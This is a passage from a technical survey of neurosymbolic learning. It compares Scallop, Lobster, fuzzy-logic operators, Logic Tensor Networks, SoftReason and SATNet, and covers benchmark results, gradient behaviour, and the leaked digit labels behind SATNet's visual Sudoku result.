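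On handwritten formulas, Scallop reached 97.85%, close to the 98.5% of a method designed for that one task. With a quarter of the 10,000 training formulas, Scallop scored 92.95% and the specialized method 93.3%. Two reinforcement learning methods did far worse. One never got above 3.6%, and the other fell from 71.7% with all the data to 5.1% with a quarter of it. Scallop's result involved a second approximation, since the network passed on only the seven most probable of 14 symbols for each image.

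For CLUTRR, the researchers wrote down 92 facts such as "a father's mother is a grandmother", and a language model extracted the relations stated in the story. Scallop did 25% better than the baselines, which included a version of GPT-3 trained on the task. When trained on stories that needed two or three reasoning steps and tested on stories that needed up to ten, it also lost accuracy more slowly than the neural models. These are comparisons with the language models of that time. In a variant of the task that supplied the relations as a graph, Scallop learned the composition facts itself. It started with all 8,000 possible combinations of three relations, each with a low probability, and adjusted the probabilities during training.

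The gain on Pathfinder depends on the baseline. Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues (2025), in *Lobster*, cite 87.4% for the neurosymbolic method and 71.4% for purely neural ones, and 89.5% versus 49.8% on larger images. Li and colleagues report a gain of only 4% over the convolutional network on which Scallop's own solution was built.

Li and colleagues inspected the symbols and found that most errors came from the networks. In CLUTRR, for example, the language model extracted only 84.7% of the family relations correctly.

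### Running time in 2023

Li and colleagues measured the following training times, in seconds per pass through the data:

| Task | Max-min | Add-mult | Top-3 | Top-10 | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 34 | 88 | 72 | 185 | 21,430 (DeepProbLog) |
| Sum of three digits | 34 | 119 | 71 | 1,430 | 30,898 (DeepProbLog) |
| Sum of four digits | 34 | 154 | 77 | 4,329 | timed out (DeepProbLog) |
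| Handwritten formulas | 89 | 107 | 120 | 8,435 | 79 (specialised method) |
| CLEVR | 1,964 | 1,618 | 2,325 | timed out | none |

With top-3 proofs, Scallop was about 300 times as fast as DeepProbLog on sums of two digits, with no loss of accuracy. On sums of four digits, DeepProbLog took 40 days for 4,000 examples.

Dropping proofs explains only part of this speedup. No sum of two digits has more than ten proofs, so top-10 keeps all of them, and it still ran 116 times as fast as DeepProbLog. The rest of the speedup must come from the implementation. DeepProbLog's running time also depends heavily on the setup. It was about 90 times shorter in Maene and colleagues' tests on the same task. Their exact method, KLay, was faster than Scallop with any of these tags, though on a different machine.

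The slowdown from raising k is clearest on longer problems. Going from k = 3 to k = 10 multiplied the time by 2.6 for sums of two digits, by 56 for four digits and by 70 for handwritten formulas. Larger tags slow the final weighted model count, exponentially in the worst case.

### Running Datalog on a GPU

Scallop runs its reasoning on the CPU, while the neural network runs on a GPU. Lobster, by Biberstein and colleagues, runs Scallop programs unchanged on the GPU. GPUs read neighbouring data fastest, so Lobster stores each table column by column. It compiles the rules into a list of simple instructions without branches, which many threads can run in step. It processes a batch of training examples together by adding a column that records which example each row belongs to.

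Lobster was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop over eight tasks. Training speedups ranged from 1.2 to 16 times, depending on how much of the time went to the neural network, which Lobster does not accelerate. On Pathfinder, training time fell from 41 to 32 hours.

Lobster's largest gains over Scallop came in predicting how RNA molecules fold, where a network scores the parts of the sequence and a grammar written in Datalog assembles the structure. Lobster was 40% slower than Scallop on the shortest sequence (28 bases) but faster on all the others, often by a factor of about 100. ProbLog, which computes exact probabilities, reached the two-hour time limit on every sequence.

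This speed comes with a restriction to k = 1. The memory for each tag on a GPU has to be fixed in advance, so Lobster stores one proof per fact, of at most 300 input facts. Biberstein and colleagues consider one proof enough for most practical programs and expect that supporting larger k would be easy. But in the 2023 experiments, Scallop did best with three proofs on CLUTRR, five on handwritten formulas and ten on VQAR. Lobster's reported speedups on the first two tasks are relative to Scallop also running with k = 1.

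Valentin and colleagues describe Dolphin (2025) as keeping symbolic reasoning on the CPU and moving only the probability and gradient calculations to the GPU. They see faster execution and better inference algorithms, such as their own DPNL, as complementary.

Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026) return to exact inference in *XLOG*. Their company's engine compiles Datalog-style programs into arithmetic circuits and evaluates them on the GPU. It reached 95.6% accuracy on MNIST addition, compared with 94.7% for Scallop, and reusing compiled circuits made its training 2.74 times as fast. Its exact inference is still slower than that of the CPU-based ProbLog2. They make no claim about training speed relative to Scallop, because Scallop's time per pass varied unpredictably with the number of CPU cores. They also found that moving data between the CPU and GPU took only about 10% of a training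 step on MNIST addition, so small tasks gain little from running entirely on the GPU.

They also tested the engine on surveillance-style video, where a rule depends on whether two people are close together. A network learned this symbol from the rule's errors, without distance labels, and the system was as accurate on new videos as it was with a hand-set distance rule. When they used the same network in a search for more complex rules about events over time, the result failed in cross-validation, a test that repeatedly holds out part of the data.

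## Fuzzy logic and other soft truth values

Scallop's max-min tags are a simple case of fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Fuzzy logic replaces "and", "or" and "not" with operations on numbers, so it can evaluate a formula once, like an arithmetic expression, without tracking which symbol assignments satisfy it, as exact inference must. Backpropagation can then carry gradients from the result to the perception network.

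### Three versions of "and" and "or"

Almost every system computes "not a" as 1 − a. For the other two connectives there are three standard families of operators:

| Family | "a and b" | "a or b" |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Product | a·b | a + b − a·b |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |

All three agree with ordinary logic when a and b are exactly 0 or 1, but they differ in between. In the toy addition, the formula for the sum 3 is "(A is 1 and B is 2) or (A is 2 and B is 1)". With the network's outputs as truth degrees, the families give these values and derivatives:

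| Method | "The sum is 3" | Derivatives for "A is 1", "A is 2", "B is 1", "B is 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.35 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Product | 0.317 | 0.303, 0.356, 0.237, 0.519 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Exact probability | 0.345 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.3, 0.6 |

The Gödel row matches Scallop's max-min tags and gives a gradient only for image B's "2". The Łukasiewicz family gives no gradient, because neither pair of digits has degrees that sum to more than 1.

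The product family comes closest to the exact gradient. Its value is too low because its "or" treats the two pairs of digits as independent, although they can't both occur. Scallop's add-mult tags avoid this error here by combining the product "and" with the Łukasiewicz "or".

### Truth degrees are not probabilities

Fuzzy logic was designed for vague statements. A man of 1.80 metres may be "tall" to degree 0.7 even though everyone knows his exact height. A perception network's 0.7 for "this is a 7" expresses uncertainty instead, because the image either shows a 7 or does not. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, point out that neurosymbolic systems often apply fuzzy operators to classification problems of this probabilistic kind.

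Fuzzy logic computes the degree of "a and b" from the degrees of a and b alone, which is why it takes little compute. The probability of "a and b" also depends on how a and b are related. If each has probability 0.5, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. When applied to probabilities, the Łukasiewicz "and" always gives the lowest possible value, the Gödel "and" gives the highest, and the product is correct if a and b are independent.

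The result can also depend on how a rule is written. In the alarm example, Mary calls if she hears the alarm and there was a burglary or an earthquake. For "hears and (burglary or earthquake)", the product family gives 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14, the exact probability. For "(hears and burglary) or (hears and earthquake)", it gives 0.145 because it treats the two occurrences of "hears" as separate events. Van Krieken and colleagues give a more extreme case for the Łukasiewicz family, in which "a or a" has degree 1 if a has degree 0.5.

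### Logic Tensor Networks

The best-known system of this kind is Logic Tensor Networks (LTN). Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, describe its language, Real Logic, which covers first-order logic. Objects are vectors of numbers, and a predicate such as "x shows digit d" is a neural network that returns a truth degree. The system treats "there exists" and "for all" as adjustable averages of the degrees a₁ to aₙ over n objects:

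there exists: ((1/n) Σᵢ aᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

for all: 1 − ((1/n) Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, both are the ordinary mean. As p grows, the first approaches the maximum and the second the minimum. A low p therefore lets a rule have exceptions. An earlier version, in *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (2017), used Łukasiewicz connectives and a mean for "for all", so that a tailless cat would not refute "every cat has a tail". The newer averages are still used, for example in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies them to loan applications.

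Training maximises the combined truth degree of all the rules. For MNIST addition, the rule is that for every pair of images labelled n, there are digits d₁ and d₂ with d₁ + d₂ = n such that the first image shows d₁ and the second shows d₂. Ordinary arithmetic selects the digit pairs that add up to n, and only those pairs receive a gradient.

In the toy example, two pairs fit the sum 3, with degrees 0.21 and 0.135. With p = 1, the rule's degree is their mean, 0.1725, which is exactly half the probability of the right answer. The gradient therefore points in the same direction as that probability's gradient, but the degree itself means little. A network that read both digits correctly and with certainty would get a degree of only 0.5, or 0.1 for a sum of 9 in the full task, which ten pairs fit. Degrees are also not comparable between answers. In the toy example, the sum 2 is more probable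 than 3 (0.365 against 0.345), but its degree is lower (0.122 against 0.1725) because it is averaged over three pairs instead of two.

Badreddine and colleagues observed the same conflict between learning and meaning. On two-digit addition, p = 1 was adequate for learning, although it gives a plain average, which is a poor reading of "there exists". Starting with p = 2 worked poorly because it gives larger gradients to the digits that the untrained network happens to favour. Raising p gradually from 1 to 6 was the most promising option. LTN reached accuracy similar to DeepProbLog's, with a running time of the same order as the purely neural baseline's. But about one run in five got stuck at the start, and the published accuracies for both LTN and the baseline are averages over the best 10 of 15 runs.

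LTN can also test whether one statement follows from others, though without the certainty of a theorem prover. Badreddine and colleagues count a statement as true if its degree of truth is at least a threshold q, such as 0.95. Gradient descent searches for network parameters that satisfy the known rules to degree q but not the new statement. If it finds none, LTN treats the statement as following from the rules, even though the search may have missed a counterexample.

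### Which operators give a useful gradient

van Krieken and colleagues compared many fuzzy operators by their derivatives and found that some of the most popular ones are unsuitable for training.

The Gödel operators pass the gradient to a single input. For the rule that all ravens are black, the minimum over a batch of images sends the whole gradient to the image that fits the rule worst, which may be a real exception, such as a raven covered in red paint. The gradient can also reverse before the formula is satisfied. For "(a or b) and (not a or c)" with degrees 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, gradient steps raise a until it passes 0.5, then lower it again, and never change b or c. From random starting points, gradient descent fully satisfied this formula in 88.8% of cases.

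The Łukasiewicz operators have the opposite weakness: their gradient is usually zero. A Łukasiewicz "for all" over n statements has a non-zero derivative only when the statements' average truth degree is above (n − 1)/n. That holds for 1/n! of all possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million for ten statements.

Some versions of "if a then c" saturate too early. They return their maximum of 1, and so give no gradient, whenever c is at least as true as a. If a has degree 0.499 and c has degree 0.5, the rule counts as fully satisfied, although the network is undecided about both statements.

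The product family gives a gradient almost everywhere, but the derivative of a·b with respect to a is b, so the gradient is weak when both degrees are low, which is when a strong one is needed. For a long "for all", the product itself also becomes too small to compute. Taking the logarithm of that product solves both problems, because it turns the product into a sum in which each statement's derivative is 1 divided by its degree. The negative of this sum is the cross-entropy loss with "true" as the label for every statement.

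van Krieken and colleagues tested the operators on MNIST with labels for 1% of the images. Rules relating pairs of digits supplied a training signal for the rest. Some of the rules concerned whether two images show the same digit, and others whether two digits add up to 9. Test accuracies were:

| Operators | "Same digit" rules | "Sum is 9" rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rules, labels only | 95.2% | 95.2% |
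| Product | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Gödel | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 95.2% |

Their best result, 98.0%, used both sets of rules and mixed operators from different families, which gives up many of the usual laws of logic. Mixing can also sharply lower accuracy. On the "sum is 9" rules, the product "and" and "or" scored 96.1% with the "there exists" and "if-then" from their own family, but 20.3% with a different pair. The rules roughly tripled the training time. Ladder Networks, a method without logic, had already reached 98.9% with only 100 labelled images.

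Later work has mostly refined the product family. Badreddine and colleagues shift its inputs slightly away from 0 and 1, where derivatives vanish or explode. Dickens and colleagues describe a 2023 successor to LTN that computes whole formulas with logarithms and works better than earlier choices. There is still no general guarantee, and Dhayalkar's *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* lists designing soft operators with provable limits on their error and gradients as an open problem. Maene and colleagues compared fuzzy and exact gradients and found that results also depend on the formulas.

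### Learned deduction in SoftReason

LTN requires hand-written rules. *SoftReason* (AbdAlmageed, 2026) keeps the truth degrees but learns which relations combine to produce new relations. Each test example pairs a photograph of a famous person with a question whose answer takes one or more steps through Wikidata, a public database of facts.

For each question, SoftReason considers up to 20 candidate entities and 100 relations. It stores a soft interpretation tensor, a table of 20 × 100 × 20 = 40,000 truth degrees, one for each statement of the form "entity u has relation p to entity v". During training, it merges known facts from the database into this table, but at test time it fills the table from the image alone.

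Deduction then adds facts using rules such as "if x was born in z, and z lies in y, then x comes from y". A classical Datalog program looks for a z that satisfies both conditions. Its consequence operator takes the current table of facts and returns a table of those that follow in one step. The relaxed version multiplies the two conditions' degrees of truth for each z and combines the products with a soft "or". SoftReason also replaces the fixed relations "born in" and "lies in" with learned weighted mixtures of all 100 relations, in eight parallel channels. It applies the operator three times and merges each round's results into the existing facts with F + T − F·T, where F is the old degree and T the newly derived one.

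These degrees are not probabilities, although AbdAlmageed describes them as approximations of probabilities. The soft "or" averages over the candidates:

C[u, v] = 1 − exp((1/m) Σ_z log(1 − B₁[u, z]·B₂[z, v]))

Here m is the number of candidates, and B₁ and B₂ are the degrees of the two conditions. If one of 20 candidates satisfies both conditions to degree 0.9 and the others not at all, the conclusion gets a degree of only 0.11, and adding irrelevant candidates would lower it further. Repeating the step with the same evidence raises the degree, to as much as 0.29 after three rounds. Scallop's lists of proofs avoid this increase, because deriving the same proof twice adds nothing.

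SoftReason answered 94.3% of the questions correctly, against 62.4% for the best earlier system in the comparison. It was right on 93.2% of one-step and 98.2% of two-step questions. The test set had no three-step questions. AbdAlmageed takes the two-step result as evidence of deduction, but did not test a version without the deduction step. The earlier systems relied on a separate program to identify the person, and SoftReason chooses among at most 20 candidates. Its training also used the database facts as labels for the table, so it had more supervision than the final answers alone.

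### Do DeepProbLog and Scallop have a gradient gap?

AbdAlmageed presents SoftReason as closing a "gradient gap" in earlier systems, and describes DeepProbLog and Scallop as pipelines that turn predictions into discrete symbols before reasoning. That description fits a hard pipeline, but not these two systems. DeepProbLog differentiates its arithmetic circuit, and its digit network learned from sums alone, which would be impossible with a zero gradient. Scallop also passes a gradient back to the network, though dropped proofs can distort it. AbdAlmageed's own survey of related work describes Scallop as a system for differentiable reasoning.

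DeepProbLog and Scallop usually need a person to supply the rules, while SoftReason learns how relations combine. Scallop can discard a proof that is needed later, but SoftReason keeps every candidate statement in its table. SoftReason trains less of its perception network than DeepProbLog, which trained its entire digit network. Its image encoder is frozen, so the error in the answer trains only the layers above it.

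### Cost and meaning

Evaluating a fuzzy formula takes time proportional to its length, however many assignments satisfy it. The rules of Sudoku, for example, can be written as 7,290 conditions of the form "these two cells are not both 4". A computer can evaluate them all in one pass, while an exact calculation must account for every valid grid. But the fuzzy result can be far from the true probability. If a network gives every digit the same probability, multiplying the degrees of the conditions gives about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰, while the true probability of a valid grid is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶. The two differ because the product treats the conditions as independent, although they share cells.

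A rule about all pairs among 10,000 images has 100 million instances, so systems evaluate it on small random batches. Van Krieken and colleagues note that the truth value then changes from batch to batch. SoftReason's deduction step grows with the cube of the number of entities, so it works on 20 candidates instead of the whole database. LTN's rule for two-digit addition ranges over 10,000 combinations of four digits, and each further digit per number multiplies that by 100.

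A soft formula can guide training or search while discrete rules make the final decision. Badreddine and colleagues measure LTN's accuracy on addition by taking the digits from the trained network and adding them with ordinary arithmetic. In Wei and AbdAlmageed's planner, a block is free to move to a degree that falls towards zero when another block rests on it. Gradient descent on these degrees proposes a plan, which the system converts into discrete moves and executes under the real rules. None of its 600 Blocksworld plans contained an illegal move, though four did not reach the goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a wrong push can be impossible to undo, it solved 33 of 55 problems, again without an illegal move.

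## SATNet and learning the rules along with the perception

Wang and colleagues designed SATNet as a neural network layer that solves a smoothed version of MaxSAT. It needs no hand-written rules. The layer starts with a matrix of random numbers, and training adjusts that matrix until it encodes the rules, using only examples of solved puzzles. In their best-known experiment, they placed the layer behind a digit network and trained both at once, so the system had to learn to read digits and to solve the puzzles from the same examples.

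### Clauses as numbers

MaxSAT can be turned into arithmetic by writing "true" as 1 and "false" as −1. A set of clauses then becomes a matrix with one row per clause and one column per variable. An entry is 1 if the variable appears in the clause, −1 if its negation appears, and 0 if neither does.

The rule "if a, then b" can be written as the clause "not a or b". Its row has −1 for a and 1 for b. SATNet adds a column for the constant "true", written ⊤, and fills it with −1. Multiplying each entry by its variable's value (1 for true, −1 for false) and adding up gives −1 − a + b. The total is −3 if a is true and b is false, which breaks the rule, and either −1 or 1 otherwise. Its square is 9 for a violated clause and 1 for a satisfied one, so minimising the sum of these squares over all clauses favours assignments that violate few of them. SATNet also scales each row according to the length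 of its clause, which makes the difference exactly 1.

Two changes make the problem smooth. The entries of the matrix, called S, may be any real numbers, so gradient descent can adjust them. And every variable becomes a vector of length 1 in a space with k dimensions, instead of a single 1 or −1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the problem is

minimise ⟨SᵀS, VᵀV⟩ subject to ‖vᵢ‖ = 1 for i = ⊤, 1, …, n

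The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. SᵀS contains a weight for every pair of variables, and VᵀV contains the dot product of every pair of vectors. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program (SDP), a type of convex optimisation problem whose unknown is a matrix, here VᵀV. The discrete problem is the special case in which every vector is either v_⊤, the vector for "true", or −v_⊤.

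The designer sets the number of clauses, m, and can add auxiliary variables, which stand for no symbol but let a small number of clauses express more complicated rules. For Sudoku, Wang and colleagues used 600 clauses and added 300 auxiliary variables to the 729 for the digits, so S has about 618,000 entries.

### The forward pass

The layer first turns each input probability z into a vector:

v = −cos(πz) · v_⊤ + sin(πz) · r

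where r is a random direction at right angles to v_⊤. A probability of 1 gives v_⊤, a probability of 0 gives its opposite, and 0.5 gives a vector at right angles to it. These input vectors stay fixed.

The layer then finds vectors for the unknown variables, one at a time. If all the other vectors are held still, the objective depends on an unknown vector v_o only through its dot product with

g_o = Σ (over j ≠ o) (s_oᵀ s_j) · v_j

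where s_j is column j of S. The unit vector with the smallest dot product points directly away from g_o, so the update is

v_o = −g_o / ‖g_o‖

The layer cycles through the unknown variables until the vectors stop changing, and converts each one back to a number between 0 and 1:

z_o = cos⁻¹(−v_oᵀ v_⊤) / π

This is the probability that a random plane through the origin leaves v_o and v_⊤ on the same side. At test time, the layer can draw such planes and set a variable to "true" when its vector is on the same side as v_⊤, a technique known as randomized rounding. It can also round z_o directly.

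Suppose the only rule is "if a, then b", and a perception network gives a probability of 0.9 that a is true. The vector for a then lies 18 degrees from v_⊤. The update puts b's vector halfway between a's vector and v_⊤, 9 degrees from each, so the output for b is 1 − 9/180 = 0.95. This is sensible because b must be true if a is, and can be true or false if a is not.

The agreement with probability theory fails if we add the rule "if c, then b" and give a and c a probability of 0.5 each. The output for b then depends on the random directions. It is 0.75 if the vectors for a and c coincide and 1 if they point in opposite directions, even though the probabilities and rules are the same. SATNet's outputs are probabilities of a rounding outcome and need not match the probability that a symbol is true.

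### The backward pass

The layer could store every update and backpropagate through all of them, but this would take a lot of time and memory. Wang and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which needs only the final vectors. Once the updates have converged, the equation v_o = −g_o/‖g_o‖ holds for every unknown variable. It must still hold after a small change to the inputs or to S, so the changes on its two sides must be equal. This gives one linear equation per unknown variable:

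‖g_o‖ · dv_o + P_o Σ (over unknown j ≠ o) (s_oᵀ s_j) · dv_j = −P_o ξ_o

Here dv_o is the change in v_o, and ξ_o collects the effects of changing the inputs and S. The matrix P_o = I − v_o v_oᵀ removes any change along v_o, because v_o has fixed length and can only change direction.

In the one-rule example, b is the only unknown variable, so the sum is empty. Turning a's vector by one degree turns b's by half a degree, and the derivative of b's output with respect to a's probability is 0.5, where argmax would have given a derivative of zero.

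With many unknown variables, the layer solves the system once for each training example, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the output vectors. The solution is a vector u_o for each unknown variable, and two formulas turn these vectors into gradients:

∂L/∂V_in = −(Σ_o u_o s_oᵀ) S_in

∂L/∂S = −(Σ_o u_o s_oᵀ)ᵀ V − (S Vᵀ) U

V_in and S_in are the columns of V and S for the input variables. The columns of U are the vectors u_o for the outputs and zeros for the inputs. The first gradient continues into the perception network, and the second updates the rules. The layer finds U by again updating one variable at a time, and each cycle takes time proportional to n·m·k, as in the forward pass.

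### What the relaxation guarantees

The update comes from Wang, Chang and Kolter's *The Mixing method* (2017). The problem in V is not convex, so an algorithm might settle on a poor solution. They show that if k is larger than √(2n), then for almost every weight matrix all the poor stopping points are unstable, so the updates tend to move away from them. They also prove that a variant with a small step size reaches the global optimum of the SDP from almost every random start. The plain version could in theory jump onto a poor stopping point, though they never saw this happen. *Low-rank semidefinite programming for the MAX2SAT problem* (2018) builds a solver for clauses of two literals on the plain version, which has no step size or penalty to tune.

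SATNet also uses the plain version, with k = √(2n) + 1, or about 46 dimensions for Sudoku. The proofs assume that every vector is free to move, but SATNet holds the input vectors fixed, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

Even an optimal solution of the SDP may not correspond to any assignment of truth values. Suppose three variables must all differ from one another. This is impossible with two truth values, and the best assignment makes two of the three pairs differ, so its dot products add up to −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Three vectors at angles of 120 degrees reach a lower total of −1.5, with a dot product of −0.5 for each pair. They seem to partly satisfy all three conditions, but rounding them to truth values always violates at least one.

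For clauses of two literals, and for the related problem of cutting a graph in two, randomized rounding guarantees an expected score of at least 87.8% of the best possible. This guarantee would be little help in Sudoku, where one broken rule makes the grid wrong. Of the 7,290 conditions that forbid two cells from sharing a digit, a grid could break almost 900 and still satisfy 87.8%. The guarantee also applies to whatever S is given, so it doesn't ensure that training has put the right rules in S.

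### The results of 2019

Wang and colleagues first tested whether the gradient stays useful through a long chain of solvers. The task was to tell whether a string of 20 or 40 bits contains an odd number of ones, with only the final answer as the label. They chained SATNet layers that shared one set of weights. Each layer took the next bit and the previous layer's answer, and had to learn to tell whether the two differ. The error on new strings reached zero within 20 passes through the data. An LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, had an error rate of 47.6% at best, little better than guessing.

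They then trained on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles and tested on 1,000. The share of test puzzles solved completely was:

| Input | SATNet | Convolutional network | The same network, told which cells to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact digits | 98.3% | 0.04% | 15.1% |
| Exact digits, variables shuffled | 98.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Images of digits | 63.2% | 0% | 0.1% |

The second row shows performance with the same random shuffle of the 729 variables applied to every puzzle. The shuffle destroyed the grid layout but preserved the logical relations, and SATNet's result did not change. The layer therefore relied on relations between variables and not on which cells were neighbours. Training on exact digits took just under three hours on one graphics card.

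The puzzles were fairly easy, with 36.2 given digits on average. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, whose system later outperformed SATNet, reports that SATNet's accuracy drops sharply on hard puzzles, below that of purely neural systems.

The visual result attracted the most attention. Wang and colleagues compared the 63.2% accuracy with the limit of about 75% they had calculated from the digit network's error rate, and concluded that SATNet could learn the rules of the game directly from pictures.

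### The leaked labels

Chang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the digit network had been learning from digit labels all along. (Their preprint is from 2023, so some bibliographies give the later date.)

The leak came from the way the code computed the loss. The SATNet layer passes its inputs through unchanged, so its output contains the digit network's reading of each image. The code compared the whole output with the finished grid, including the cells that the puzzle shows as images:

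loss = Σ (given cells) error + Σ (empty cells) error

If an image shows a 7, the first sum compares the network's reading of it with the label 7, which is ordinary training on labelled digits and involves no reasoning. When the inputs are exact digits, the first sum is always zero, so the flaw had no effect on the symbolic results. The correction, which Chang and colleagues call output masking, is to count only the empty cells.

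They ran the original code and the corrected code with ten random seeds each, where a seed determines the random starting values. The average shares of test puzzles solved were:

| Loss | Exact digits | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All cells, as in the original code | 97.6% | 11.9% |
| Empty cells only | 97.6% | 0% |

Without the leaked labels, the digit network never read digits better than chance. The 11.9% average comes from the two seeds that succeeded, which implies that each solved about 60% of the test puzzles, close to the published 63.2%. In those two runs, the digit network first learned to read digits from the leaked labels while the system solved no puzzles, and the SATNet layer began to learn the rules only afterward. In most of the eight failed runs, the digit network learned slowly, and the SATNet layer never adapted to it.

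Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, later traced the failed seeds to the software. The GPU code for the backward pass had a small bug. The program also took the predictions for the given cells from the SATNet layer's output instead of directly from the digit network. The two sets of predictions are identical, but their gradients differ. With both problems fixed, the system with digit labels solved 66.5% of the puzzles, and its results varied little between runs. The system without digit labels still solved none and filled in 11.2% of cells correctly, about what guessing among nine digits gives.

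Each half of the task can be learned alone. Given exact digits, SATNet learns rules that solve almost every puzzle of this type. Given the rules, a network can learn the digits. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* uses the same puzzles with the leak removed, and its digit networks reached close to 99% accuracy with several methods that are given the rules of Sudoku. When both the digits and the rules are missing, neither half can start learning, because the digit network's first readings are noise, which leaves S no regularities to learn from, and the gradient through a random S gives the digit network no useful direction.

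The gradient is well defined for every parameter throughout. Chang and colleagues compare SATNet in this respect with neural networks hundreds of layers deep, whose gradients were always easy to define but which needed careful starting values, normalisation between layers and adaptive learning rates to train successfully.

### The MNIST mapping test

Chang and colleagues also built a much easier test of whether a differentiable solver can learn what its symbols stand for. A digit network turns one MNIST image into ten variables, and the SATNet layer must map these to ten output variables, one for each digit. The only label is the correct output variable.

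The layer has to learn a one-to-one matching between its input and output variables. Any of the 3.6 million matchings will do if the digit network assigns digits to its ten variables to match. The label also fully identifies the digit, unlike a sum of 9 in MNIST addition, which several pairs of digits can produce. Chang and colleagues set the pass mark at 99% accuracy, which ordinary digit classifiers reach. They describe the test as a sanity check, since a network without a solver can pass it by learning the labels directly.

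Some versions of SATNet did no better than chance. The learning rates, which set the size of each training step, had a large effect. Average test accuracy over ten seeds, with the number of complete failures in brackets, was:

| SATNet layer's learning rate | Digit network 0.001 | Digit network 0.0001 | Digit network 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.9% (9) | 90.0% (1) | 96.3% (0) |
| 0.0001 | 17.4% (8) | 74.6% (0) | 96.1% (0) |
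| 0.00001 | 14.8% (9) | 31.7% (5) | 72.4% (0) |

The system worked best when the digit network learned much more slowly than the SATNet layer. The digit network had to learn first when labels were leaked, but without leaked labels it can learn nothing useful until the layer returns a meaningful signal, so fast early changes to the digit network are harmful.

Using too few clauses also led to poor accuracy or complete failure. Adding auxiliary variables should make the layer more expressive, but having too many for the number of clauses could stop it learning altogether. Chang and colleagues argue that this happens because most of the clauses then involve auxiliary variables unrelated to the input.

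Two more changes brought SATNet to the pass mark. Training the digit network with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, raised accuracy from 96.3% to 98.6%. Replacing the network's final softmax with a sigmoid, which sets each output independently to a value between 0 and 1, raised it to 99.1%. The sigmoid also made accuracy depend less on the size of the digit network. With the smallest of three networks, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 98.8%, and with the largest from 67.6% to 97.2%.

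For comparison, an ordinary network with two extra layers in place of the solver averaged 72.1% and failed on three seeds. But the settings that passed the mapping test did not transfer to visual Sudoku, where every version that Chang and colleagues tried still failed without digit labels.

### Grouping the images first

Topan and colleagues solved visual Sudoku without digit labels by pretraining the digit network. They first sorted the images into nine groups by appearance using InfoGAN, a neural network that discovers distinguishing features of images as it learns to generate them. When InfoGAN succeeded, about 95% of the images were in a group that mostly contained their own digit. Topan and colleagues then trained a smaller digit network to reproduce the groups.

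After this step, the network can tell digits apart but cannot name them. For example, group 4 might contain the sevens. If the groups were perfect, the network would lack only a permutation, a one-to-one matching of the nine groups to the nine digits. SATNet can learn the rules under any naming, because the rules of Sudoku stay the same when the digits swap names, but the training labels use the correct names.

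Topan and colleagues therefore introduced a loss that finds the matching while the layer learns the rules. For group i and digit j, it compares the cells where the layer predicts i with the cells where the finished grid has j:

Mᵢⱼ = exp(−CE(yⱼ, ŷᵢ))

loss = 1 − meanᵢ maxⱼ Mᵢⱼ

CE is the cross-entropy, which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. If group 4 contains the sevens and the layer solves the puzzles correctly, M₄₇ is close to 1 and the rest of row 4 is close to 0. The loss reaches zero only when the groups match the digits one to one. Because the maximum made training difficult, Topan and colleagues replaced it with a smoother function.

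They kept the digit network fixed during this stage and had to stop early because the layer soon began to memorise the training puzzles. The layer filled in only 22.3% of cells correctly at that point, but this was enough to reveal the matching. They then fixed the matching, returned to the ordinary loss on the empty cells, and trained the layer and the digit network together.

In an optional last step called proofreading, Topan and colleagues inserted a linear layer between the digit network and SATNet, initialized it to nearly copy its input, and trained only that layer. This raised the share of solved puzzles from 62.8% to 64.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. The result is close to the 66.5% reached by the corrected system that learned from digit labels.

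The gradient through the solver did help in the last stage. The digit network started with groups that were about 95% accurate and ended up reading 98.9% of the digits correctly, with labels only for cells without images. It could use this signal because it was already nearly right.

The grouping step adds knowledge that the puzzles do not contain. It assumes that there are exactly nine symbols, that images of the same symbol look alike, and that the most obvious differences between images are differences between symbols. MNIST digits fit these assumptions well, but a grouping by slant or stroke thickness would be useless for Sudoku. Training worked only when the groups were at least about 88% accurate, and four of ten InfoGAN runs did not reach that level. The 64.8% therefore comes from runs in which the grouping succeeded.

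To test whether SATNet can work around a misread digit, Topan and colleagues also changed one given digit in symbolic puzzles. SATNet solved only 3.2% of the puzzles that still had a solution after the change and none of the others. The layer keeps its input vectors fixed, so unlike a weighted solver, it cannot overrule a reading.

### Using the symmetry of the rules

Lim, Oh and Yang (2022), in *Learning Symmetric Rules with SATNet*, made the rules easier to learn by reducing the number of parameters. Swapping two digits throughout a finished Sudoku grid, or two rows within the same band of three, keeps the grid valid, so the weights in C = SᵀS should not change under such swaps. The weight for a pair of variables then depends only on whether their cells share a row, only a band of rows, or neither; on the same three options for columns; and on whether the digits are equal. That leaves 3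 × 3 × 2 = 18 numbers to learn.

With these 18 parameters, the layer solved 99.2% of test puzzles, compared with 97.9% for SATNet with 300 auxiliary variables and 88.1% for SATNet without any. Training was two to four times as fast. On a second task, filling in five missing stickers on a Rubik's cube, the symmetric version reached 66.9% and the other two reached about 56%.

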